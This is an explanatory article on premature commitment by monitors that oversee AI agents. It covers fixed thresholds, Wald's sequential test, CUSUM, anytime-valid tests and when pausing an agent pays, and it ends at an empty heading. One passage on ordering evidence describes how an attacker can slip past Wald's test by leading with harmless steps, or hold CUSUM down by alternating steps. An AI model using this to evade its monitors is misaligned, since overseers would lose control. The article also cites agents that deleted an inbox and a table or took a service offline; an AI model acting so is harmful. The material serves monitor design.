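# Premature commitment in AI monitoring: acting on accumulated evidence before later signals can correct it

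## What premature commitment is

Premature commitment is a failure in which an automated system becomes confident from the evidence it has gathered about a case, takes a step that is hard or impossible to undo, and does not use the evidence that arrives afterwards. It is a particular concern for monitors, the separate programs that watch AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, command line or payment system, that works through a task in many steps with little supervision. A monitor scores the agent's steps as they happen and can raise an alarm, pause the agent or shut it down. Agents can also commit too early, for instance by buying a product before its full price appears.

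In a hypothetical run of ten steps, a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new host. The agent copies the customer table to an unfamiliar folder, pauses the nightly backup, requests administrator rights and opens a connection to a server outside the company's network. These four steps would also fit a data theft, and at the fourth the monitor's score passes its limit, so the monitor shuts the agent down. It therefore never sees the remaining six steps, in which the agent would have matched the server to the approved work order, confirmed that it belongs to the new hosting provider, compared the row counts, restarted the backup, given up its administrator rights and deleted the temporary copy. The company is left with a half-moved database and no backup running.

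*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar real run. A monitor tracked a coding agent, built on the small model Ministral 3 8B, as it repaired bugs in open-source software. The monitor was meant to save computation by stopping runs that were going to fail. Its evidence score starts at 1. With the paper's settings, a step that matches any of seven learned warning rules (on repeated failed actions and tool errors, for example) raises the score by about 6.5%, and a step that matches none lowers it by about 23%. From step 50 onwards, the monitor stops the run once the score reaches 100.

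In a task about the permissions of uploaded files, the agent found the inconsistency at step 18, changed the setting at step 19 and saw both upload types agree at step 28. Yet every step matched some rule, and the score climbed from 2.14 at step 12 to 102.57 at step 73. The monitor stopped the run just after the agent searched the documentation. The researchers had a recording of the complete run, so they know it would have succeeded without the interruption.

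### The parts of the failure

In both runs, evidence adds up until the system's apparent certainty, the confidence it reports or acts on, passes a limit. The system then takes a step that is hard to reverse, and later evidence has no effect. A commitment is a decision after which the system acts in a way that is hard or impossible to undo, or stops weighing new evidence. It is premature if the system makes it before using evidence that would have changed the decision, whether that evidence is already available or will soon arrive.

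That last condition excludes many cases. If the agent in the database run had been stealing data, shutting it down at step four would have been quick and correct. If it had been innocent but its next six steps had looked just as bad, the shutdown would have been a mistake but not premature, because waiting would not have helped. Calling a commitment premature is therefore a claim about how the run would have gone if it had continued.

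Researchers who study agents use "premature commitment" in slightly different senses. *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents on sites whose interests differ from the buyer's, uses it to mean treating missing, delayed, conflicting or misread information as settled. One model, GPT-5.6-Terra-low, made a worse purchase than it could have in 35 of 60 episodes, each time choosing a product whose full price emerged late. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve the term for settling early in a way that prevents useful revision. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) relates the idea to the older least-commitment principle of classical AI planning, under which a planner delays each decision until the constraints of the problem require it.

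How often agents commit too early seems to depend heavily on the task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) counts premature commitments by simulated customer-service agents running on two OpenAI models, and finds them in 58 of 300 airline episodes but only 2 of 240 retail episodes. The error is also easy to miss when reading the transcript. Language-model judges of the same GPT-4.1 tier as the agents passed as acceptable between 9 and 11 of the 11 cases that human reviewers had confirmed.

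### How later evidence is lost

The simplest way for a monitor to miss evidence is to stop reading a conversation too early. Suppose a monitor flags a conversation at its fourth message, sends a report to a security team and moves on to the next conversation. The user's fifth message explains that the alarming request came from a chemistry exam. That message is available, but the monitor has closed the case, so it never reads the explanation or corrects its report.

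A shutdown is more drastic because it prevents later evidence from being produced. After the monitor of Chen and colleagues stops a live run at step 73, there is no step 74 to inspect. Banning an account likewise ends its messages. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) points out that when a system abandons an agent's attempt and starts a new one, it gives up whatever chance of success the old attempt still had, and the new attempt gets only the remaining budget. A monitor can therefore predict failures accurately and still cause harmful decisions if the abandoned runs would have done no better after a restart.

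A monitor can also read later evidence without correcting its judgment. Suppose the monitor in the database run had flagged the agent as a thief but left it running. If the agent then gave up its administrator rights, the monitor would record an attempt to look harmless. If it deleted the temporary copy, the monitor would record the destruction of evidence, but keeping the copy would also have counted against it. Once an action and its opposite both raise the score, nothing the agent does can clear it. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a related process inside agents that carry out long research tasks. An early commitment narrows the hypotheses under consideration, suppresses conflicting information and makes recovery harder, so later steps reinforce the first decision.

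The remedies therefore differ. A monitor that has stopped reading only needs to be switched back on. More data would not help a monitor that interprets everything to fit its first view. After a shutdown, the missing evidence usually can't be recovered.

### Errors that resemble it

A false alarm, meaning a flag on a safe case, need not involve any commitment. If the flag only sends the case to a person, that person can dismiss it and the agent carries on. A false alarm is also a premature commitment when it triggers something irreversible and later evidence would have corrected it. Chen and colleagues illustrate why a better limit may not help. Another of their runs, in which the agent kept retrying an edit that could not work, ended in failure. Its evidence curve up to step 73 was identical to that of the successful run, so no limit on that score could have separated the two at that point.

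The intervention an alarm triggers therefore matters as much as how well the alarm detects problems. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot-control models, evaluates alarms by the cost of the interventions they trigger. In its two main conditions, where the robot's own policy was strong, no monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening. Changing the intervention while keeping the same alarm could improve the outcome, but not enough to change that result.

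Poor calibration is a mismatch between stated confidence and actual frequency. A well-calibrated monitor can still commit prematurely. Suppose it reports a 90% chance of harm in each of 100 runs and is right in about 90 of them. If it shuts down all 100 at step four, it stops about ten safe agents, and if the next few steps would have revealed which ten, it stopped those too early. Whether waiting would have been worth the harm done by the other 90 in the meantime is a separate question. A badly calibrated monitor may do little damage if it can only pause the agent for a minute.

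Settling, the easiest of these to confuse with premature commitment, means that a system's behaviour or internal state becomes stable during a run. A system that has found the right answer should settle. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks which action a model would choose if forced to decide at successive points in its reasoning. The chance that this preference changes by the next point falls from 0.133 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.019 in the last, and a change can make the decision better or worse. The June 2026 abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* applied the term premature commitment to agents that settle early on one reading of the evidence and then defend it. In the revised paper, Mehta and Datta distinguish settling from premature commitment because stable runs can be correct or confidently wrong.

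### Clearing a case too soon

Premature clearance is the opposite error, in which the system judges a case safe and stops examining it, although later evidence would show harm. If a monitor stops checking an agent after four steps of orderly, well-documented work, the agent can send the customer table anywhere at the fifth step without the monitor detecting it. In an ordinary miss, the monitor keeps examining the case and can still correct its mistake. For example, the monitor of Chen and colleagues let 69 of 98 failing test runs continue, but it scored them to the end and could have stopped any of them later.

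OpenAI's handling of a ChatGPT account in 2025 is a possible example. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's ban of Canada school shooter's account raises scrutiny*, the company banned the account that June for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and considered referring it to the police. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, a referral required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and OpenAI judged that the account did not meet that test. Months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

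The case fits the definition only partly. OpenAI decided against a referral without judging the user harmless, and its ban also ended the stream of messages from that account. Neither report establishes that further messages would have met the threshold for a referral. The police also had their own evidence, having removed guns from the home and later returned them. A lower threshold would have had drawbacks too. The Straits Times reports OpenAI's concern that such interventions distress young people and their families, and a human rights lawyer's warning against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police.

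### Unfinished runs and lasting actions

A monitor that is to prevent harm has to judge a prefix, the part of a text or sequence of actions seen so far. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, define it exactly for agents that use websites. The prefix at step *k* consists of the task, every page, piece of agent text and action up to that step, and the page that the latest action brought back. The monitor turns this record into an estimate of

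r(k) = P( y(k) = 1 | prefix up to k ),

where y(k) equals 1 only if the run eventually fails and step *k* falls at or after the first critical error that the agent never corrects. The difficulty is that y(k) depends on steps the monitor has not seen. An error at step eight may be fatal, or the agent may repair it at step nine.

Early steps can also mislead monitors because failed and successful runs often begin alike. When Pan and colleagues trained monitors on data that marked every step of a failed run as failing, the monitors cut short 87% to 93% of successful runs at a risk limit of 0.5. Marking only the steps from the uncorrected error onwards reduced this to about 28%.

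An agent's mistakes also last longer than a chatbot's. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that a chatbot's error is informational, so the reader can notice it and discard the answer before anything else changes, whereas an agent's error is operational. The agent deletes a record, submits a form or triggers a payment, and further text cannot undo that. The harm grows with each step, because steps three and four rely on an unverified assumption made at step two. The agent also usually proceeds without recording what it did not know or giving a person a chance to step in. They cite a failure mode from Microsoft's AI Red Team in which an agent, asked to "get rid of" one record, deletes the whole table. Built In's *How Do You Know When an AI Agent Has Gone Rogue?* describes how an agent at Meta erased the inbox it was supposed to manage, and how one at Amazon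 tore down and rebuilt a deployment environment, which took a cloud service offline for 13 hours.

The contrast between chatbots and agents is less absolute than the argument implies. People act on bad advice from chatbots, sometimes irreversibly, and a programmer can undo an agent's edit to a version-controlled file in seconds. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, says the need for real-time failure detection depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, their reversibility and what the agent's design lets it do. The same considerations apply to the monitor, because shutting down a run is also an action. Pausing the database run while the monitor gathered more evidence would have left the company able to undo the intervention.

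### What different kinds of evidence can show

Chen and colleagues prove bounds on how often their monitor stops a run that would have succeeded, assuming that future runs do not differ systematically from the recorded ones. No proof can establish that the agents a company deploys next year will resemble the ones in its recordings. In one worked illustration the bound is 3%, while in their experiment the monitor stopped 3 of 22 successful test runs, or 13.6%. The figures are compatible, because the illustration uses convenient values and a sample of 22 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 35%.

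In controlled experiments, researchers can let the agent finish, replay the recording to the monitor and see what it would have missed by acting early. This makes experiments the most direct evidence of premature commitment, but their results may not carry over to live use. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors that judged reasoning step by step reached a balanced accuracy of 0.614, compared with 0.637 for monitors that saw the complete reasoning and 0.5 for guessing. The paper treats the gap between the monitors as a sign that live monitoring can be much harder than tests on finished text suggest, but not as a measure of how much harder.

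Records from real use show how much harm failures do, but they seldom show how a stopped run would have ended. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates runs that hit a fixed step budget from runs that ended because the agent produced unusable output. A budget cuts off promising and hopeless runs alike, whereas unusable output is a sign of trouble. Like endings caused by unusable output, a monitor's shutdowns are selective, because they fall on the runs that looked worst. If the monitor stops every run whose score is above its limit, no run with a comparable score remains to show how such runs end. A company that keeps only these records can count its monitor's shutdowns, but it cannot tell how many were premature.

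## Fixed thresholds and stopping rules

In the 1940s and 1950s, mathematicians developed statistical rules for how much evidence to collect before acting. They designed these rules for factory inspection, where testing each extra item costs money and a wrong decision can mean scrapping a good batch. The rules limit how often decisions are wrong, provided the evidence fits their assumptions.

### A limit on each score

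The simplest alarm is a first-crossing rule. The monitor gives each step *k* a momentary score s(k), based on that step alone, and raises the alarm at

τ = the first k for which s(k) ≥ c,

where c is a fixed limit. If no score reaches c, there is no alarm. The rule has no memory. With a limit of 0.90, an agent that scores 0.89 on twenty steps in a row passes, while an agent that scores 0.91 once and 0.10 everywhere else sets off the alarm. If the alarm is also latching, meaning that it stays on when later readings return to normal, that one high score decides the case.

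A long run gives a safe agent many chances to cross the limit. Suppose its score has a 1% chance of crossing at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in K steps is then

1 − 0.99^K,

which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. An engineer who tested the limit on single steps would report a false alarm rate of 1%, yet the monitor would interrupt nearly two-thirds of safe 100-step runs. To bring the rate for the complete run down to 1%, the engineer would have to cut the chance per step to about 0.01%. That takes a higher limit, which more of the unsafe runs will stay below.

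The 63% figure assumes that a safe agent's scores are independent from one look to the next. If the score never changed during a run, the chance of a false alarm would stay at 1% even after a hundred looks. Real scores usually fall between these extremes, so it is better to count alarms per run than per step. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for metrics measured at each turn of a conversation, picking the most sensitive limit that keeps the share of unchanged streams raising any alarm within the target. Without such an adjustment, a standard significance test in *Who Drifted* (2026) with a nominal 5% error rate, repeated at every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

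### Wald's test

A monitor can instead combine the evidence from all the steps so far. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which weighs two hypotheses against each other, here that a case is unsafe and that it is safe. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable it is if the case is unsafe than if it is safe. The test starts at L(0) = 1 and multiplies these ratios together:

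L(k) = L(k−1) × P(observation k if unsafe) / P(observation k if safe).

It has two boundaries, A below 1 and B above 1. When L(k) rises to B, the monitor stops and declares the case unsafe. When L(k) falls to A, it stops and declares the case safe. Between the boundaries lies the deferral region, where it takes another observation. For a target false alarm rate α and a target rate β of clearing unsafe cases, Wald's boundaries are

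B = (1 − β) / α and A = β / (1 − α).

The upper boundary limits false alarms because any sequence of observations that ends there is at least B times as probable in an unsafe case as in a safe one. The probability that an unsafe case ends there is at most 1, so the probability that a safe case does is at most 1/B.

Suppose a warning sign, such as a request for extra permissions, appears at 70% of steps if the case is unsafe and at 30% if it is safe. Before the run starts, the case is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Both target error rates are 5%, so B is 19 and A is 1/19. A step with the sign multiplies L by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a step without it multiplies L by 3/7. L therefore depends only on the net count, which is the number of steps with the sign minus the number without it. At a net count of three, L is 12.7, which is still below B. At four, L is 29.6, and the monitor stops with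 a confidence of 29.6/30.6, or 96.7%, that the case is unsafe.

The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) give an exact formula for the false alarm rate when every observation multiplies L by either t or 1/t. The rate is (1 − A)/(B − A), where A and B are the values of L at which the test actually stops. In this example, A is 1/29.6 and B is 29.6, so the test flags 3.3% of safe cases and, by symmetry, clears 3.3% of unsafe ones. Both rates are below the 5% target because L jumps from 12.7 to 29.6, past the threshold of 19.

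The test takes 9.3 steps on average. A monitor that took the majority verdict after a fixed number of steps would need 19 to do as well. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the case is safe or unsafe. A rival test therefore cannot use fewer steps on unsafe cases, even by using more on safe ones. The result applies to independent observations and two fully specified hypotheses. The test minimises only the average number of observations, and doesn't account for the harm an unsafe agent does in the meantime or the damage from a mistaken shutdown.

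### CUSUM and cases that change

Wald's test assumes that a case is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. An agent may instead work normally for an hour and then follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. By then the test has usually cleared the agent prematurely. Removing the lower boundary keeps the monitor running, but after 100 safe steps the net count is about −40, and it would take about 110 unsafe steps to reach four.

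The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. In its common form it adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios but never lets the total fall below zero:

C(k) = max( 0, C(k−1) + log likelihood ratio of observation k ).

The alarm sounds when C(k) reaches a limit h. In the example, C(k) amounts to a count that goes up by one at each warning sign and down by one otherwise, but never falls below zero. Even a hundred safe steps therefore don't offset later warning signs, and the monitor never clears the case. The table compares the rules when each raises the alarm at a count of four.

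| Rule | Safe 100-step runs with an alarm | Average steps to a decision if unsafe from the start | If the case turns unsafe after 100 safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 3.3% | 9.3 | Has usually cleared the case already |
| Wald's test without the lower boundary | 3.4% | 10 | Needs about 110 more steps |
| CUSUM | 58% | 8.2 | Needs at most 8.2 more steps on average |

CUSUM's high false alarm rate comes from the same floor that makes it quick. Because it keeps starting afresh, a run of misleading observations will eventually trigger a false alarm in any safe case, on average after 115 steps. Raising the limit to eight increases the average time to a false alarm to about 3,800 steps, while the average detection delay grows only from 8.2 steps to 18. Among rules with the same average time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, a result that Ramdas (2026), in *A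 complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, attributes to Moustakides. This result, like the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, assumes that the observations follow a known pattern.

An average time to a false alarm is a weaker guarantee than it may appear. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models of loan risk with a restarted sum, a relative of CUSUM. The sum crossed a limit of 20 in 49% to 58% of simulated 144-month histories with no change. Setting limits using whole simulated histories reduced this to between 3.8% and 5.4%. The stricter limits can also suppress alarms on real data. One model's sum passed 20 in August 2011 but never reached the stricter limit.

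A rule can also meet a required average while raising many alarms very early. One that raised an alarm at step 1 in half of all safe runs and at step 229 in the other half would average 115 steps too. Ramdas studies a stricter requirement, under which the chance of a false alarm by step *n* is at most *n*/γ, where γ is the required average. With γ at 115, the rule could raise an alarm within the first ten steps in at most 8.7% of safe runs.

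### Peaks of certainty

A monitor with a limit of 96.7% acts when its confidence first reaches that level, so its confidence is then the highest it has been. If the monitor's probabilities are correct, that is no reason to expect its confidence to fall afterwards.

Let p(k) be the probability that the case is unsafe, given the evidence up to step *k*. With a correct model and a case that does not change, p(k) is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value:

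E[ p(k+1) | evidence up to step k ] = p(k).

If a drop in the monitor's confidence were predictable, its confidence should already be lower. In the example, a monitor at 96.7% confidence has a 69% chance of seeing another warning sign, which would raise its confidence to 98.6%, and a 31% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 92.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 96.7%, the monitor's current confidence.

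Suppose the monitor kept reading indefinitely after each alarm. In about 98% of flagged cases, its confidence would later rise above 96.7%. In the other 1.9%, confidence peaked at the alarm. All of these are false alarms, because in an unsafe case warning signs keep appearing and confidence eventually climbs higher. A reviewer could see this pattern afterwards, but the monitor could not have used it, because it can't recognise a peak until confidence has fallen from it.

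Stopping at four signs is therefore not an error in itself, although it can still be premature in a particular case. If six steps without the sign follow the first four with it, the net count ends at −2 and the chance of danger falls to 15.5%. A monitor that shuts the agent down at four never reads those six steps. After the fourth sign, however, the chance that the next six steps would all be free of it was only about 0.45% (one in 220). Reading on would leave the monitor's confidence unchanged on average, but in a rare case like this one it would reverse the decision. Whether that is worth the wait depends on the downsides of acting and of waiting.

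A noisy momentary score, by contrast, often passes a high limit partly by luck, so the next score tends to be lower. In the first example, where a safe agent's score has an independent 1% chance of crossing the limit at each step, the score after a false alarm is back below the limit 99% of the time. The suspicion about peaks is therefore right for a first-crossing rule on noisy scores. A developer can check for this in recorded runs by tracking scores of, say, 95% over the following steps. If they fall to 85% on average in runs that did not change, they were not correct probabilities.

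### Where the calculation breaks down

The martingale argument holds only if the probabilities are correct, and dependent evidence often makes them wrong. Suppose the monitor in the example counts every observation twice, perhaps because two detectors react to the same event. It now stops at a real net count of two and still reports 96.7%, although its evidence supports only 84.5%. False alarms rise from 3.3% to 15.5%. It also stops after 3.4 steps on average instead of 9.3, so it looks faster and just as sure. An agent that retries one broken command ten times can have the same effect, because it produces ten warning signs with a single cause.

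Overlapping data can do far more damage than double counting. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that forecasts the next 96 values of a series and starts a new forecast at every step. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so one unusual stretch inflates the error scores for many steps in a row. A monitor designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs raised one in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every target was new, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the targets overlapped and everything else stayed the same. Monitors of AI agents risk a similar problem if they reread the whole transcript at each step and multiply the resulting scores as though each were new evidence.

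The monitor's model of safe behaviour may also be wrong. If a new kind of task makes the warning sign appear in 40% of safe steps instead of 30%, false alarms rise to 16.5%, slightly above the rate caused by double counting. At 50%, the test flags half of all safe cases. The monitor reports the same 96.7% confidence in each of these situations, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error.

A low estimate of danger goes out of date if the case can change. Suppose a safe agent has a 1% chance of turning unsafe at every step and stays unsafe once it has turned. If a monitor clears the agent at a 3.3% chance that it is already unsafe and stops reading, the agent is more likely unsafe than safe 66 steps later. A system that learns as it runs can also mask a change from its own monitor. Han and colleagues found that their forecasting system adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which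 its errors looked normal again. An identical forecaster that did not learn kept making large errors, which could still have revealed the change.

Finally, someone may choose the order of the evidence. If four of ten steps show the warning sign, the chance of danger is 15.5% in any order. But Wald's test shuts the agent down if the four signs come first, clears it if four harmless steps come first, and reaches no verdict if signs and harmless steps alternate. The test's error rates already account for this effect when nobody has arranged the order. An attacker who knows the rule, however, can begin with four harmless steps and act once the monitor has cleared the agent. CUSUM resists this attack because harmless steps can't lower its count below zero. But if the attacker follows every suspicious step with a harmless one, CUSUM's count never rises above one.

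### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test keeps its false alarm guarantee however often the monitor checks the data and whenever it stops. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a monitor as α-valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α under every process its model allows. A first-crossing rule with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step does not meet this definition for any α below 100%, because the chance of at least one false alarm approaches 100% as the run gets longer.

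The idea can be explained as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the case is unsafe, at odds that would be fair if the case were safe. In a safe case, no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units to at most 1 in 20. If the alarm sounds only when the money reaches 1/α units, the false alarm rate is at most α, however long the run.

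Ramdas gives the proof for a broader class of evidence scores called e-processes. An e-process is never negative, and in a safe case its expected value is at most 1 whenever the monitor stops. If the monitor stops when the score reaches 1/α, the expected value is at least 1/α times the chance of stopping. Because the expected value is at most 1, the chance of stopping is at most α. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is the simplest such score. In the running example without the lower boundary, the chance that a safe case reaches a net count of four is (3/7)^4, or 3.4%, even in an unlimited run.

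These tests are most useful on borderline cases. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026) studies systems that must decide whether to reuse an existing specialised model or create a new one when their data change. On cases right at the dividing line, ordinary confidence intervals recomputed at every look led to a decision in 64% of runs, although those decisions were little better than chance. Valid sequential methods deferred in 90% to 97% of runs, but on clear cases they took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide. The delay was smaller in the benchmark of *What Changed?* (2026), where an e-process raised no false alarms and took 20% longer than a monitor without a valid guarantee.

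The guarantee limits the share of safe cases that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are wrong. If 10 in 10,000 runs are unsafe and α is 5%, the monitor may flag all 10 of them along with about 500 safe ones, so only about one alarm in 50 would be right. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed cases or detection delay. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tracks whether a model's stated probabilities still match events. It may react too slowly to a change that follows a long quiet period, and it may raise an alarm when the model has become better calibrated.

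Above all, the guarantee depends on its assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) tested what happens when real data violate those assumptions. They added a filter to three existing forecasting models to correct the forecasts as new data arrived. A monitor checked the filter's errors for signs of lasting change, using a betting score with α at 5%. Its guarantee required the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. They ran three versions of the set-up on five real data series, including electricity use, road traffic and weather.

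The monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs. If the textbook guarantee had applied, the expected number of runs with an alarm would have been at most about 7. The runs were not independent, since they all came from the same five real series, and those series may contain real changes. But Han and Qu also ran the system on artificial data with no change, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. When they fed the monitor independent random scores instead, it raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs. The monitor's arithmetic alone therefore does not explain the alarms, which came from the scores that the rest of the system produced.

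The monitor also departed from the textbook method in several ways, including a reset after every alarm, so it had no proven guarantee of its own. In a follow-up, Han, Li and colleagues applied the textbook method to saved scores from the real series, and it crossed its limit in all 180 runs. They traced the alarms on artificial data to the filter's estimate of the noise, which was still settling when monitoring began. A longer warm-up removed those alarms, but fixing the estimate did not stop the alarms on real data. Using only every 96th score, so that the forecasts no longer overlapped, cut the share of crossings from about 65% to about 4%. A monitor that uses so few scores will usually take longer to detect a real change.

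Each false alarm reset the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty and made it react more strongly to new data for 50 steps. During an unusual episode in the weather series, the monitor raised a new alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so this response, which was meant to be temporary, never lapsed. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst moment was 12 times that of the same filter without a monitor. With the other two, the error grew past the study's cut-off in all six runs. The reset was enough to cause this on its own, but the stronger reaction to new data was not. Han and Qu conclude that better detection would not have been enough, because none of the methods they reviewed provides a response that does only limited harm when the alarm is wrong.

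## When it pays to defer judgement

Wald's test takes target error rates as inputs, so the designer must decide whether a monitor should accept 1%, 5% or 20% false alarms. That choice depends on how bad a mistaken shutdown, a missed harm and a delay would each be. The designer can use these losses to calculate where the deferral region between clearing a case and acting on it should begin and end.

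### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for deferring in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970, on machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine can name a character or leave it to a person. Deferring carries a fixed loss, and a wrong reading carries a larger one. Under Chow's rule, the machine defers whenever the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from deferring. If a wrong reading has a loss of 10 and deferring has a loss of 1.5, the machine should defer when its best guess has more than a 15% chance of being wrong. With only two possible answers, it should defer when its confidence in each lies between 15% and 85%.

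Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, applies the rule to a specialised AI agent that must either act on a task or pass it on. Acting earns g on a task within the agent's competence and loses L on one where a mistake is fatal. Passing the task on costs p in both cases. If q is the chance that the task is fatal, acting is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average, so the agent should pass the task on when

q > (g + p) / (g + L).

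When g and p are 1 and L is 99, the limit is 2%. If L rises to 999, the limit falls to 0.2%. Qian concludes that the threshold is an economic quantity, and that a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change.

However, no threshold can separate cases that look the same to the system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record what they destroy. An agent clearing out a scratch branch then looks the same as one damaging the main code. Qian proves that in such a situation, the system lets through the same share of fatal cases as of harmless ones. Moving the threshold changes both shares together. The check that decides when to defer therefore has to use information that the system's own confidence doesn't reflect.

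### What a pause is worth

Suppose a monitor estimates an 80% chance that an agent is dangerous. Permanently blocking a safe agent causes a loss of 10, and so does letting a dangerous one continue. The monitor can also pause the agent, at a loss of 0.5, and wait for one more signal, such as a check on the server the agent has contacted. The signal is right 90% of the time, whether the agent is dangerous or safe, and the pause prevents all harm while it lasts.

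Blocking now loses 10 in the 20% of cases where the agent is safe, or 2 on average. Letting the agent carry on loses 8 on average. Pausing and then following the signal loses 0.5 for the pause, plus 10 in the 10% of cases where the signal is wrong, or 1.5 on average. Pausing is the best choice, even with an 80% probability that the agent is unsafe.

The 1.5 figure does not depend on the monitor's earlier confidence. It plays the same role as the penalty for declining to decide in Chow's rule, so pausing is the best option when the monitor's confidence is between 15% and 85%.

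If a wrong block does more damage than a missed harm, the range of probabilities where pausing is best shifts upwards, because blocking is justified only when harm is more likely. Suppose a wrong block carries a loss of 50, perhaps because it leaves a database half-moved and the repair takes a week. Pausing then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of harm is between about 39% and 97%. At 80%, the expected loss is 10 for blocking now, 8 for letting the agent carry on and 2.3 for pausing.

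Economists call the benefit of postponing such a choice option value. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners who look only at average benefits will make irreversible choices too readily. A planner who leaves a valley wild can still flood it for a reservoir next year, after learning more, but can't restore a flooded one. Leaving it wild is therefore worth more than its average benefit. In the first version of the example, a monitor that considered only blocking the agent or letting it carry on would block and lose 2, and being able to wait reduces that loss by 0.5.

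A monitor often has two irreversible options, while the planner has only one. Blocking the agent may ruin a legitimate migration, and allowing it to continue may let the customer table leave the company. Irreversibility then favours a reversible step such as a pause, which keeps both choices open, over leaving the agent alone. But a pause may not stay reversible for long. In the database run, the nightly backup was switched off, so each further night on hold would have put more data at risk.

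### Signals that cannot change the decision

When the estimated chance of danger is 95% and either mistake carries a loss of 10, pausing for the same signal is a waste. The monitor blocks the agent if the signal points to danger, and it still blocks if the signal points to safety, because the chance of danger falls only to 68%. The pause adds a loss of 0.5 without changing the decision. The signal can change the decision only if the initial estimate is between 10% and 90%, and near either end of that range it does so too rarely to make up for the loss from pausing.

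A signal that isn't worth obtaining alone can be worth obtaining if a second one can follow. If the chance of danger starts at 91%, one reassuring signal lowers it to 53%, and a second independent one lowers it to 11%. If the monitor can obtain any number of independent signals at 0.5 each, the range in which deferring is worthwhile widens to between 8% and 92%.

Signals that share their errors add much less. Nagaraj and Lee show that if the errors of any two monitors have correlation r, averaging N monitors leaves a fraction

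r + (1 − r)/N

of a single monitor's error variance. With r at 0.5, five monitors leave 60% of it, and no number of monitors can bring it below 50%. A fifth monitor reading the same activity log as the other four is worth little, since a falsified log would mislead all of them.

The value of waiting also depends on which evidence the monitor looks for. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) studies a decision-maker who can look for proof of either of two possibilities before taking an irreversible action. In the paper's introductory example, a search finds proof 85% of the time if the possibility is true, and never if it is false. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure of danger and has time for one search. If it looks for proof of danger and finds none, the chance of danger is still 57%, so it will block the agent whatever the search finds. Looking for proof of safety,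 such as the approved work order in the database run, can change its decision and cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.5%.

A monitor that is fairly sure of its view should look for evidence against it. If the monitor is less certain at the start and has more searches left, looking for proof of the likelier answer can be the better strategy, because it has time to search again if one search fails.

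### When harm continues during the pause

A pause may not stop all the harm. An agent may already have started a transfer that continues while the monitor waits. Let f be the share of the total harm that a dangerous agent does during the pause. Even if the signal then exposes the agent, that share is lost. With p as the chance of danger and both mistakes costing 10, pausing now loses

1.5 + 9fp.

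At 80% confidence, pausing becomes worse than blocking once f exceeds about 7%. The table shows how the region shrinks.

| Share of the harm done during the pause | Pausing wins if a wrong block costs 10 | Pausing wins if a wrong block costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% to 85% | 39% to 97% |
| 10% | 16% to 78% | 42% to 95% |
| 30% | 21% to 67% | 49% to 91% |
| 50% | 27% to 59% | 58% to 88% |
| 70% | 41% to 52% | 71% to 85% |
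| 85% | Never | Never |

The range of risk estimates for which it pays to defer judgement shrinks at both ends. When danger is fairly likely, the monitor should block sooner, because harm builds up during the delay. If the agent is probably safe, the monitor should let it carry on, because a pause no longer prevents enough harm to justify the interruption.

Che and Mierendorff prove a related result for a decision-maker who gathers evidence continuously. The range of beliefs over which it is best to defer widens as evidence becomes easier to gather or mistakes do more harm. If evidence is hard enough to gather, the best policy is to act at once, however uncertain the decision-maker is.

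### The case against waiting

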